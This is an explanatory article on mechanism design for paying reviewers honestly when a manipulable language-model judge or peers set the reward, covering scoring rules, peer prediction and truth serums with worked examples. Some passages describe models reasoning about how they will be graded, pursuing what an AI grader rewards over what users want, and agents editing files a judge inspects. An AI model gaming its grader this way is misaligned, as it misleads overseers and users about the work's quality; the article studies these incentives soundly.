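# Incentive-compatible rewards when a manipulable model acts as the judge

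## What goes wrong when a model's verdict decides the payout?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired outcome. Part of the field studies how to pay people for information only they have, so that telling the truth is in their interest. Language models have given this problem a new form because they now do much of the grading. A model reads a piece of work and returns a verdict on its quality, and the verdict determines what the author receives.

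*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes why developers began using language models as judges. Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Automatic metrics, which compare a text with a reference answer, struggle with open-ended work. Language models can apply a written rubric to any number of texts at machine speed, so developers adopted their verdicts for ranking models, for filtering the synthetic data on which later models train, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Students' marks can also depend on such verdicts. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies peer grading, where students review one another's homework and a language model can score the reviews. Here, a *quality judge* means a model in any of these roles, one that rates a report or picks the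 better of two, and whose verdict sets the reward.

### One proof, one reviewer

Suppose a payer hires human reviewers and AI agents to check whether mathematical proofs are sound. Each reviewer submits a *report*, which may be a label, a probability or a page of comments, and a quality judge scores it. The *payout* is what the reviewer gets for the report, which is money in this case but could be a ranking score or a training reward in others. The *private signal* is what the reviewer actually concluded from reading the proof. The payer never sees this signal, only what the reviewer chooses to write.

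Suppose 60 of every 100 incoming proofs are sound, and everyone knows this. Then a reviewer's *prior*, the probability they assign to a proof being sound before reading it, is 60%. A careful reviewer clears 90% of the sound proofs and finds the gap in 85% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 proofs, that reviewer clears 54 sound ones and 6 flawed ones, and objects to 34 flawed ones and 6 sound ones. So the reviewer should believe that a proof they cleared is sound with probability 54/60, or 90%, and that a proof they objected to is sound with probability 6/40, or 15%.

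A payout rule is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting earns an agent at least as much as any other strategy, given what the others do. If the truth about each proof eventually comes out, there is a standard way to get this, a *proper scoring rule*: a formula for scoring probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when forecasters state their real beliefs. The logarithmic rule is a classic example. The reviewer states a probability q that the proof is sound, and receives ln q if it turns out sound and ln(1 − q) if it turns out flawed. A reviewer who really believes p expects

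p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expression is highest at q = p. The proof reviewer's expected payouts are as follows.

| | states 90% | states 60% | states 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| found no gap (believes 90%) | −0.33 | −0.55 | −1.72 |
| found a gap (believes 15%) | −1.97 | −0.86 | −0.42 |

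The scores are negative because logarithms of probabilities are negative. The payer can add a constant to turn them into a positive wage without changing the incentives. In each row, the honest report scores highest, and repeating the prior, which requires no reading, scores lower.

Some formulas that use the truth lack this property. Suppose the payer pays q when the proof is sound and 1 − q when it is flawed. A reviewer who believes the proof has a 15% chance of being sound expects 0.745 from reporting 15% and 0.85 from reporting zero, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

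Under the logarithmic rule, honesty is a *dominant strategy*: it does at least as well as any alternative whatever other agents do, because the formula doesn't use their reports. If the payout depends on the report of a *peer* (another reviewer of the same proof), the rule has to rely on a weaker property, a *truthful equilibrium*, in which all agents report honestly and no single agent gains by changing strategy. This property doesn't cover the case where the other agents are dishonest.

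### Why the text alone is not enough

Without access to the truth, the quality judge scores only the text of the review, so a reviewer's expected payout u(r) depends only on the submitted report r. This holds even if the judge is random, its rubric runs to ten pages or the payer keeps the rubric secret, because the reviewer's private signal can reach the judge only through r. The two rows of the table above therefore become identical, and the report with the highest expected payout is the same for a reviewer who found a gap, one who found none and one who never opened the file.

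Suppose the judge gives 8 points to a review that locates a gap in a named lemma and 6 to a review stating that every step checks out. A reviewer who found nothing wrong earns two more points by inventing a gap. If the payer raises the second score to 9, reviewers who did find a gap earn more by not reporting it. If u is the payout for each report, honesty is optimal in both cases only if u(gap) ≥ u(no gap) and u(no gap) ≥ u(gap), so the two payouts must be equal. A flat fee is incentive-compatible, but only in the trivial sense that lying earns nothing extra. It gives reviewers no reason to tell the truth either, and if reading a proof takes an afternoon, their best strategy is to skip the reading.

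Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work by Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline, note that when language models score peer reviews, fabricated comments can have a higher expected score than genuine ones.

Showing the judge the proof as well as the review helps, but only as far as the judge can follow the mathematics. You et al. write the verdict of an ordinary model judge as J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation and C is whatever context the payer supplies. If C includes the proof, the payout depends on the proof, which is also where the reviewer's signal came from. If the judge would have spotted a gap unaided, reporting it honestly pays. But people hire reviewers for the subtle gaps that the judge would miss. When the reviewer can foresee that the judge will miss a gap, the argument applies again with the proof held fixed, so the highest-scoring review of that proof is the same whether or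 not the reviewer saw the problem.

### What the payout has to depend on

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose the payout depends on the report r and on some other quantity Z that the reviewer does not control. For each possible report, a reviewer with signal s expects the average payout over Z, given s. If Z is independent of s, that average is the same for every signal, so the reviewer's best report does not depend on what they observed. A payout can therefore reward honesty only if it also depends on something correlated with the reviewer's signal, such as the truth, a peer's report, or evidence that the judge gathers for itself. Correlation alone is not sufficient, as the rule that paid for exaggeration shows.

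Lu and colleagues show how to score free text when the truth is known. They build on a method of Wu and Hartline in which the language model breaks the instructor's reviews of an assignment into separate points, such as "the base case is wrong", and marks whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or is silent. The model gives no opinion on quality. A proper scoring rule compares its marks with the instructor's review of the same homework.

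One such rule, called V-shaped, works like this for a point that holds in 20% of homeworks. A student who says nothing about the point scores 0.5. Asserting it scores 1 if it holds and 0.375 if it doesn't, while denying it scores 0.625 if it doesn't hold and 0 if it does. A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.5 from asserting the point (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375), and the same from denying it or saying nothing. A student who has read it and knows whether the point holds expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7 from answering honestly. If that student makes up a criticism they know is false, they score 0.375 instead of 0.625. The guarantee depends on the model correctly matching text to points. Misreading the student's review can weaken the incentive to be honest, though a poor choice of points doesn't.

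This needs an instructor who has reviewed the homework, and often nobody has. Peers are the substitute that theorists have studied longest. The remaining substitute is evidence that the judge collects itself. The survey by You and colleagues covers systems that do this, which they call agentic judges. An agentic judge retrieves documents, runs code or inspects files, and updates its view after each check before giving a verdict. For a proof, it might run a formal proof checker. When they compared five of these judges on three benchmarks, the gains over ordinary judging were uneven, though the benchmarks mostly tested agreement with preferences, where outside evidence helps least. The payer also has a problem if the agent under evaluation can write to the files that the judge inspects, because those files are then more of the agent's own text.

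### Inaccurate judges and manipulable judges

A judge is *inaccurate* when it is often wrong about reports written without the judge in mind. It is *manipulable* when an author can raise the score by changing the report without adding relevant information. A judge can have either fault without the other. One that flips a coin is inaccurate but impossible to manipulate, since no wording improves the odds. Another might rank 95 of 100 ordinary pairs of reviews correctly but favour any review that cites a lemma by number. Once reviewers discover this, they can cite lemmas just to raise their scores. Random errors tend to cancel over many payouts, but an error that authors can trigger at will raises their payout every time.

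Accuracy is the easier of the two to measure, and models score poorly on work without an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. *TASTE* kept the 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Every other model tested scored within the range of chance.

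Even Fable 5's score of 60% was only about two standard deviations above chance, since random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The pairs also aren't independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them.

The humans' 77% also looks less impressive given that, before discussion and without any filter for confidence, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time. A payer who replaced the model with a single expert working alone might gain very little. Opus 4.6 had also graded and filtered the proposals over several rounds before the test, which had probably removed the differences that a model can easily see. That would lower the models' scores, and it is a mild version of what happens whenever authors use a judge's verdict to select their work.

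The labels in TASTE are preferences, and a model can disagree with experts without being wrong about research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but its labels also come from reviewers' scores, in this case for soundness. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures results instead. Models and human experts designed series of experiments on eight research problems, and a fixed coding agent carried out the models' designs. The study then compared how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result doesn't contradict the TASTE findings, because designing experiments is a different skill from ranking other people's proposals, but it does make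 it risky to treat the TASTE figures as a measure of models' research judgment in general.

For the payer, the more useful part of TASTE may be the errors it found, because authors can exploit some of them but not others. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This is a serious inaccuracy, but an author who does not control the order cannot exploit it, and the payer can average over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the motivating question, against the rubric's instructions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared one rose by 17 points. Any author can exploit this bias by writing a proposal that echoes the question more closely. The researchers measured it on finished proposals, with no authors trying to exploit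 it, so how much it would distort verdicts if authors did try is unknown.

Some models at least think about their graders, though whether agents look for such openings is an empirical question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model's written reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had the impression that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's opinion, not a measurement. An agent can also exploit the judge without reasoning about it, because training on the judge's verdicts reinforces whatever wording happened to score well.

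## How can honest reports be rewarded when nobody can check them?

If nobody will ever learn whether a proof is sound, the payer can still give it to two reviewers separately and compare their reports. What one reviewer concludes is evidence about what the other concluded, so a peer's report provides the correlation that the payout needs. The payer doesn't need a judge of quality, because each reviewer submits only a label, "sound" or "flaw", and a fixed formula converts the labels into payments. Reviewers therefore can't earn more by polishing their prose. The formula is hard to design because the obvious one gives some reviewers a financial reason to lie.

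To see why, suppose the gaps in proofs are harder to find than in the earlier example, and 80% of incoming proofs are sound. A reviewer has a 0.9 probability of concluding that a sound proof is sound, and a 0.4 probability of missing the flaw in a flawed proof and concluding that it is sound. Given the truth about a proof, the reviewers' conclusions are independent, so if one misses a flaw, the other is no more likely to miss it.

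Overall, a reviewer concludes "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. A reviewer who found no flaw should believe the proof is sound with probability 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, and expect an honest peer to report "sound" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. For a reviewer who found a flaw, these probabilities should be 0.08/0.20 = 0.40 and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

### Paying for agreement

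The obvious formula, which theorists call *output agreement*, pays a dollar whenever the two labels match. A reviewer who found a flaw and thinks the proof is probably flawed still expects only 40 cents from reporting the flaw and 60 cents from reporting "sound", because the peer has probably reported "sound".

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, and so will not report the bad experience if agreement earns points.

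According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), when there are only two possible signals, agreement pay makes honesty an equilibrium if reviewers who get either signal think their peer probably got the same one. In the example, this holds for reviewers who found nothing, whose peer also found nothing with probability 0.85, but fails for those who found a flaw, whose peer found one with probability 0.40. The condition holds for both signals in the earlier example, where 60% of proofs were sound and reviewers caught 85% of the flaws. Reviewers there who clear a proof expect the peer to clear it with probability 0.83, and those who object expect the peer to object with probability 0.74. So agreement pay works when flaws are common and easy to see, but fails when they are rare and easy to miss, which is when a payer most needs reviewers to speak up.

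### Turning the label into a forecast

Miller and his co-authors fix this with a method they call *peer prediction*. The reviewer still submits only a label. The payer uses the prior and the error rates to calculate the probability that someone with that signal should assign to the peer reporting "sound", which is 0.85 after a "sound" label and 0.60 after a "flaw" label. The payer then scores this forecast against the peer's actual label with a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives four possible payouts.

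| | peer reports "sound" | peer reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| reviewer reports "sound" | ln 0.85 = −0.163 | ln 0.15 = −1.897 |
| reviewer reports "flaw" | ln 0.60 = −0.511 | ln 0.40 = −0.916 |

A reviewer who found a flaw expects a score of 0.6 × (−0.511) + 0.4 × (−0.916) = −0.673 from honesty and 0.6 × (−0.163) + 0.4 × (−1.897) = −0.856 from lying. A reviewer who found none expects −0.423 from honesty and −0.572 from lying. The reviewer who found a flaw expects the peer to disagree 60% of the time. But a "sound" label would commit that reviewer to a confident forecast that the peer will also report "sound", and the penalty is heavy in the 40% of cases where the peer reports a flaw.

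By choosing a label, the reviewer chooses which of two forecasts the payer will score. The honest label selects the forecast that matches the reviewer's real belief about the peer, and a proper scoring rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. This argument assumes that the peer is honest, so it shows that honesty is an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. Everyone reporting "sound" without reading is also an equilibrium, and it earns each reviewer −0.163, compared with an average of −0.473 for honest work.

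The argument also works only if the two forecasts differ, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. They prove that it fails only for a vanishingly small set of priors and error rates. But the forecasts can be nearly the same, and then honesty earns only slightly more than lying. In their example, half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. After a bad experience, an honest report earns −0.69 and a false one earns −0.75.

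A designer can also break the condition by accident. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had a team of AI agents design incentives for honest grading, including a peer-prediction scheme. The team's automated reviewer rejected the scheme because it compared each grader with a statistic constructed to be independent of the grader's own signal.

### What it costs to make someone read

Honest labels are of little use if reviewers don't read the proofs. If the peer is honest, a reviewer who skips the reading does best by always reporting "sound", which earns −0.509 on average. Reading and reporting honestly earns −0.473, only 0.037 points more. Multiplying every reward by the same factor preserves the incentive for honesty, so Miller and colleagues recommend raising the factor until the difference outweighs the effort of reading.

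This is expensive in the example. If an afternoon of reading is worth $100 to the reviewer, one point has to be worth at least $2,727, which puts the best and worst payouts about $4,700 apart. If the payer adds a constant to every payout so that nobody owes money, the average payout is about $3,900. A smaller constant could bring the average down to $100, but a reviewer would owe about $3,800 whenever they report "sound" and the peer reports "flaw", which happens to honest reviewers 12% of the time.

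The payer can reduce these swings by scoring each reviewer against several peers and paying the average. This removes the noise in the peers' signals but not the risk from the proof itself. With three or more reviewers, the payer can also balance the budget by subtracting from each reviewer's payout the score of another reviewer whom they cannot influence.

Much of the expense comes from the logarithmic rule. With the same numbers, the payer could return to rewarding agreement but pay more for the rarer label: $500 when both reviewers report "sound" and $2,000 when both report "flaw". A reviewer who finds a flaw then expects $800 from honesty and $300 from lying. A reviewer who finds none expects $425 from honesty and $300 from lying. Someone who doesn't read expects $400 whatever they report, and someone who reads expects $500, which just covers the afternoon. The payer has to know how often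 honest reviewers report "flaw", because the four-to-one ratio of payments matches how much rarer that label is than "sound".

### What the payer has to know

The strongest assumption behind peer prediction is that all reviewers share one prior and one view of the error rates, and that the payer knows both. In the example, where the payer computes the payouts from a prior of 80%, honesty is still the better choice for a reviewer with a different prior, as long as it is between about 48% and 93%. Above that range, a reviewer who found a flaw is so sure that the peer missed it or disagrees that clearing the proof pays better. Below it, a reviewer who found nothing does better by reporting a flaw.

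Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, point out that this is circular. If people rated honestly without the mechanism, the payer doesn't need it, and if they didn't, their ratings give the wrong prior.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats the need for a known prior as a major obstacle to using peer prediction in practice. It describes two established ways around this: learning how reports relate from many similar tasks, and asking reviewers to forecast one another's answers. It then proposes taking the forecasts from a language model. A payer who does this no longer needs a model to judge quality but still relies on a fallible one for forecasts, so the incentives depend on how closely its probabilities match the reviewers'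 own.

The other assumptions matter less in the example but could matter more in practice. Reviewers must care only about the average payout, not its spread. If they dislike risk, the payer can use the score as their chance of winning a fixed prize. Reviewers must also have no relevant knowledge beyond the signal they report. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a mixed panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the payer asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may distort it so that the forecast computed from it better fits the guess. Asking for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view removes this incentive, provided the ratings cover everything that helps to predict the peer. Finally, reviewers' errors must be independent given the truth, which is a strong assumption for two copies of the same language model.

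*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that a formula using only the labels can work without the prior, but only if reviewers' beliefs are restricted. Paying simply for agreement works for any mixture of priors, as long as each reviewer, after reading, thinks their own signal is the most likely one for a peer. Without a restriction of this kind, no formula works. In the running example, a reviewer who found a flaw expects the peer to report "sound" with probability 0.60. A reviewer with the same error rates who thinks only 23% of proofs are sound, and who finds no flaw, also expects the peer to report "sound" with probability 0.60. If the payout depends only on the two labels, each label a reviewer could report has the same expected payout for both of them. The same label is therefore best for both, although they saw opposite things. To tell them apart, the payer needs more information from the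 reviewers than a label.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published a mechanism that gets this information by asking for a forecast. Under the *Bayesian truth serum*, the reviewers still share a prior but the payer need not know it. Each reviewer submits a label and a forecast of how the labels of all the reviewers will be distributed. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, set out the payout as the sum of two scores. In a large population these are

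information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

prediction score = Σₖ x̄ₖ · ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of reviewers who reported label k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, and yₖ is the reviewer's own forecast. The information score uses only the label the reviewer reported, while the prediction score sums over both labels.

The prediction score uses the logarithmic rule again, with the actual shares as the outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. A reviewer who found a flaw has an expected score of −0.14 for honestly forecasting 60% "sound", and −0.32 for copying the 85% forecast of reviewers who found no flaw.

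The information score is positive when a label is more common than the reviewers collectively predicted. This favours honesty because what reviewers find changes how common they expect each label to be. Suppose every reviewer expects 20% of labels to be "flaw" before reading. Finding a flaw raises that estimate to 40%, while finding nothing lowers it to 15%. A reviewer who found a flaw therefore expects the crowd to underestimate how many others found one, because the crowd includes people who found nothing. For the same reason, reviewers who found nothing expect the crowd to underestimate "sound".

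If the proof is flawed, 60% of a large population report "flaw". Reviewers who found the flaw forecast that 40% will report "flaw", and the others forecast 15%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is therefore 0.40^0.6 × 0.15^0.4 = 0.27, and the "flaw" label scores ln(0.60/0.27) = 0.80. If the proof is sound, only 10% report "flaw" and the geometric mean is about 0.165, so the label scores −0.50. A reviewer who found a flaw thinks the proof is flawed with probability 0.6, so their expected score for reporting "flaw" is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × (−0.50) = 0.28. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

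| label | score if the proof is sound | score if the proof is flawed | expected after finding a flaw | expected after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flaw" | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| "sound" | 0.09 | −0.54 | −0.29 | 0.03 |

Bayes' rule makes the intuition about underestimated signals exact. Let t be the truth about the proof. In a large honest population, x̄ₖ is P(k | t), the probability of label k given the truth. A reviewer with signal j forecasts P(k | j), so the information score is the average of ln[P(k | t) / P(k | j)] over the signals j in the population. Because signals are independent given the truth, this ratio equals P(t | k, j) / P(t | j). The denominator is the probability that a peer with signal j assigns to the truth, and the numerator is the probability that peer would assign after also learning of a signal k. Each reviewer therefore earns the average amount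 by which their label would raise the log probability their peers assign to the truth, if they took it as honest.

For a flawed proof, the label "flaw" would raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 40% for peers who found nothing, a ratio of 4, and from 60% to 90% for peers who found it, a ratio of 1.5. The average logarithm of these ratios across peers is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.5 = 0.80, as in the table. This is a logarithmic scoring rule on the truth, so honest labels maximise the score. The payer can compute the score without knowing the truth because the shares in a large crowd reflect the truth.

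When the weights are equal, the two scores add up to zero across a large population, so the payer has to add a fee if reviewing takes work. The reviewers could also all agree to swap the meanings of "sound" and "flaw" and earn the same amount. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for mechanisms of this kind in general, a payer who doesn't know the prior cannot detect such a swap.

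### Three reviewers instead of a crowd

The original serum can reward lying in small groups, and few payers will hire a crowd to read one proof. The version for finite groups compares a reviewer with each colleague in turn. For each pair, it counts the other reviewers' labels and adds one imaginary label of each kind, so that no label's share is zero. With three reviewers, each comparison uses one real label and two imaginary ones.

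In the running example, a reviewer who found nothing then expects an information score of −0.59 from reporting "sound" and 1.51 from inventing a flaw. The imaginary reports keep the share of "flaw" labels at one third or more, while a colleague who found nothing forecasts 15%, so "flaw" nearly always seems surprisingly common. With these numbers, honest labels are the better choice for everyone only once there are 13 reviewers. Witkowski and Parkes found the same kind of failure with a different prior, where three agents each expected a total of −0.45 from honesty and 0.30 from lying. The required group size depends on the prior, so a payer who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether the group is big enough.

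Their *robust* serum works for any group of three or more, but only with two possible labels. It collects the same two reports and pays for the forecast in much the same way, but it pays for the label differently. To score reviewer A's label, the payer takes reviewer B's forecast y, the probability of a "sound" label, and moves it up if A reported "sound" and down if A reported "flaw". It moves by y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller, so the shifted forecast y′ stays between 0 and 1. The payer then scores y′ against reviewer C's label. Under the quadratic rule, y′ earns 2y′ − y′² if C reports "sound" and 1 − y′² if C reports "flaw". If A believes C will report "sound" with probability p, A's expected loss relative to a forecast of p is (p − y′)², so A does best when y′ is as close as possible to p.

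Suppose A found a flaw. If B found nothing, B forecasts a 0.85 chance that C will report "sound". The payer moves that forecast to 0.70 if A reports "flaw" or to 1.00 if A reports "sound". If A knew what B had seen, A would put the chance at 0.70, which matches the forecast for "flaw". If B found a flaw too, B's forecast of 0.60 moves to 0.20 or 1.00, and A's belief would be 0.45, which is closer to 0.20. A doesn't know what B found, but reporting "flaw" is better in both cases. On average, honesty earns A 0.75 and lying earns 0.60. A reviewer who found nothing earns 0.85 by being honest and 0.81 by lying. This works for any shared prior because B's forecast always lies between the two beliefs that A could hold after learning B's signal. The combined score for label and forecast always stays between 0 and 2, whereas under the original serum a single forecast of 0% or 100% can produce an unlimited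 loss.

### Reviewers who start from different beliefs

Both versions of the serum still require the reviewers to share a prior. Witkowski and Parkes dropped that requirement in 2012, again for two labels. Before handing over the proof, the payer asks each reviewer for the probability that a peer will conclude it is sound. After the reviewer reads the proof, the payer asks again and infers the reviewer's signal from whether the probability rose or fell. The payer uses that signal only to score the reviewer's peers. The reviewer is paid the sum of two proper scores, one for each forecast, and so has no reason to misstate either.

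Comparing each reviewer's first and second forecasts resolves the case that no formula based on labels alone could handle. The reviewer with the 80% prior found a flaw and lowers the forecast from 0.80 to 0.60. The reviewer with the 23% prior found nothing and raises it from 0.51 to 0.60. Both end with the same belief about the peer, but the payer can tell them apart because their forecasts moved in opposite directions. This works only if the payer gets the first forecast before the reviewer has seen anything. That is easy to arrange when the payer controls the file, but it can't be done if people arrive with their opinions already formed.

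Asking for two probabilities is a burden, so Witkowski and Parkes also designed a version in which the second report is a plain label. The payer shifts the reviewer's first forecast up or down by a fixed amount δ and scores the result. The first forecast now affects both payments, which gives the reviewer a reason to distort it. With δ = 0.2, a reviewer who really expects 80% does best to state 74%. The optimal distortion depends only on δ and the forecast, so the payer can apply it for the reviewer, which makes the true forecast the best one to submit. To use this version, the payer has to know a lower bound on how much any reviewer's signal changes their forecast.

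### Finding the right answer without paying for it

Comparing actual and predicted answers can also help a payer decide what to believe. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "yes" was less popular than predicted. Their *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, in this case "no".

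The rule matters for a proof when a gap is so subtle that most reviewers miss it. Suppose 60% of reviewers clear a flawed proof and 90% clear a sound one, with the prior still at 80%. A majority clears the proof either way. But if it is flawed, reviewers predict on average that 81% will vote "sound", and only 60% do, so the rule selects "flaw". Weighting votes by confidence would not reliably catch the flaw. Prelec and his colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, which no method using only those two inputs can tell apart.

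They tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could seldom overturn the majority. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. The artworks are most like the proof reviewers' situation, since expensive pieces are rare and people are reluctant to call a piece expensive. When a work was worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, while a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

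The rule assumes honest input but doesn't reward it. A respondent who wants one answer to win can forecast a low share for it, so that its actual share looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues recommend adding the truth serum's payments to discourage this. In the running example, a reviewer who found a flaw but wants the proof accepted could forecast 10% "sound" instead of 60%. With those payments, the false forecast would lower the reviewer's expected score by 0.75 points, more than the 0.57 lost by lying about the label. Whether that deters the reviewer depends on how much they value a point compared with getting the proof accepted.

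## How can reports be scored by the information they share?

The mechanisms so far pay for one proof at a time, so the payer needs either a known prior or forecasts from the reviewers. A payer with many similar proofs needs neither. If two reviewers each label a hundred proofs, the payer can see from the labels how common "flaw" is and how often the reviewers agree.

### Subtracting chance agreement

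Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh based a payment on this idea in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). The paper deals with people who label images or grade classmates' work when nobody can observe their effort. The payer picks a proof that both reviewers have read and pays the first reviewer a dollar if their labels match. The payer then picks two other proofs, compares the first reviewer's label for one with the second reviewer's label for the other, and takes back a dollar if those match. Labels for unrelated proofs match only by chance, so the second step cancels the matches a reviewer could get without reading.

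In the running example, honest reviewers report "sound" on 80% of proofs, and two of them give a shared proof the same label 76% of the time. Their labels for unrelated proofs match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so an honest reviewer earns 76 − 68 = 8 cents on average. If both always write "sound", their labels match on both shared and unrelated proofs, so they earn nothing.

Paying reviewers only for agreement gave those who found a flaw a reason to hide it, and the subtraction removes that reason. Reviewers don't know which step the payer will use a proof for, so each label has an expected cost. "Sound" costs 80 cents and "flaw" costs 20 cents, because the peer labels 80% of unrelated proofs "sound" and 20% "flaw". A reviewer who found a flaw has a 40% chance of matching the peer with "flaw" and a 60% chance with "sound", so on average "flaw" gains 20 cents and "sound" loses 20 cents.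 A reviewer who found nothing gains 5 cents on average from "sound" and loses 5 cents from "flaw". The payer doesn't have to know any of these numbers, because the reports on other proofs set the costs.

The proofs must look alike before anyone reads them, or reviewers could base their labels on the visible difference. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) also requires that there be only two labels and that every pair of reviewers' signals be positively correlated.

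With more labels, requiring an exact match is too strict. If the choices are "sound", "minor gap" and "fatal gap", two reviewers who noticed the same problem may grade it differently. Shnayder and colleagues' *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced *Correlated Agreement*, which keeps the two steps but changes what counts as a match. For labels a and b, let Δ(a, b) be the probability that two honest reviewers give a and b to the same proof, minus the probability if their labels were independent. Labels a and b count as a match if Δ(a, b) is positive.

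The payer needs only the sign of each Δ, not its size. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best: no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs may be identical. If "minor gap" and "fatal gap" have identical rows, the two reports always earn the same, so a reviewer loses nothing by calling a fatal gap minor. The payer can learn the signs from reports on many proofs, but honesty is then only approximately optimal.

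### Measuring the information in a label

The average payment of 8 cents also measures how much one reviewer's label reveals about the other's. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) generalizes this by paying each agent the mutual information between their report and a peer's. An *information score* is any payout based on an estimate of that mutual information.

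Two honest reviewers both report "sound" on 68% of proofs, both report "flaw" on 8%, and disagree on 24%, with 12% each way. If their labels were independent, these figures would be 64%, 4% and 16% each way. For labels x and y, the ratio of actual to independent frequency is

r(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)).

It is 1.06 when both report "sound", 2 when both report "flaw", and 0.75 when they disagree. Independent labels would give 1 everywhere. *f-mutual information* adds up the departures from 1:

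I_f(X; Y) = Σ P(x) · P(y) · f(r(x, y)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, which is 0.028 here. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation, which is half the sum of the gaps between the actual and independent frequencies. It is 0.08, exactly the average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the ½, which doubles the payouts without affecting incentives.

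Another measure is the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two labels it is 0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04, and it too is zero when the labels are independent. The next table shows how the three measures change when one reviewer switches strategy and the peer stays honest.

| reviewer's strategy | Shannon information | total variation | determinant (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|
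| honest | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| reports half of the flaws as "sound" | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| swaps the two labels | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| always reports "sound" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No strategy beats honesty, and the *data-processing inequality* explains why. Suppose a reviewer turns each signal x into a label x′, perhaps at random, without seeing the peer's report y. The new ratio r(x′, y) is then a weighted average of the old ratios r(x, y), where each weight is the probability that x was the signal behind x′. For the reviewer who hides half of the flaws, the ratio for "sound" when the peer reports "flaw" is 0.89, an average of 0.75 with weight 8/9 and 2 with weight 1/9. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. So f(r(x′, y)) is at most the matching average of f(r(x, y)), and summing over all pairs gives

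I_f(X′; Y) ≤ I_f(X; Y).

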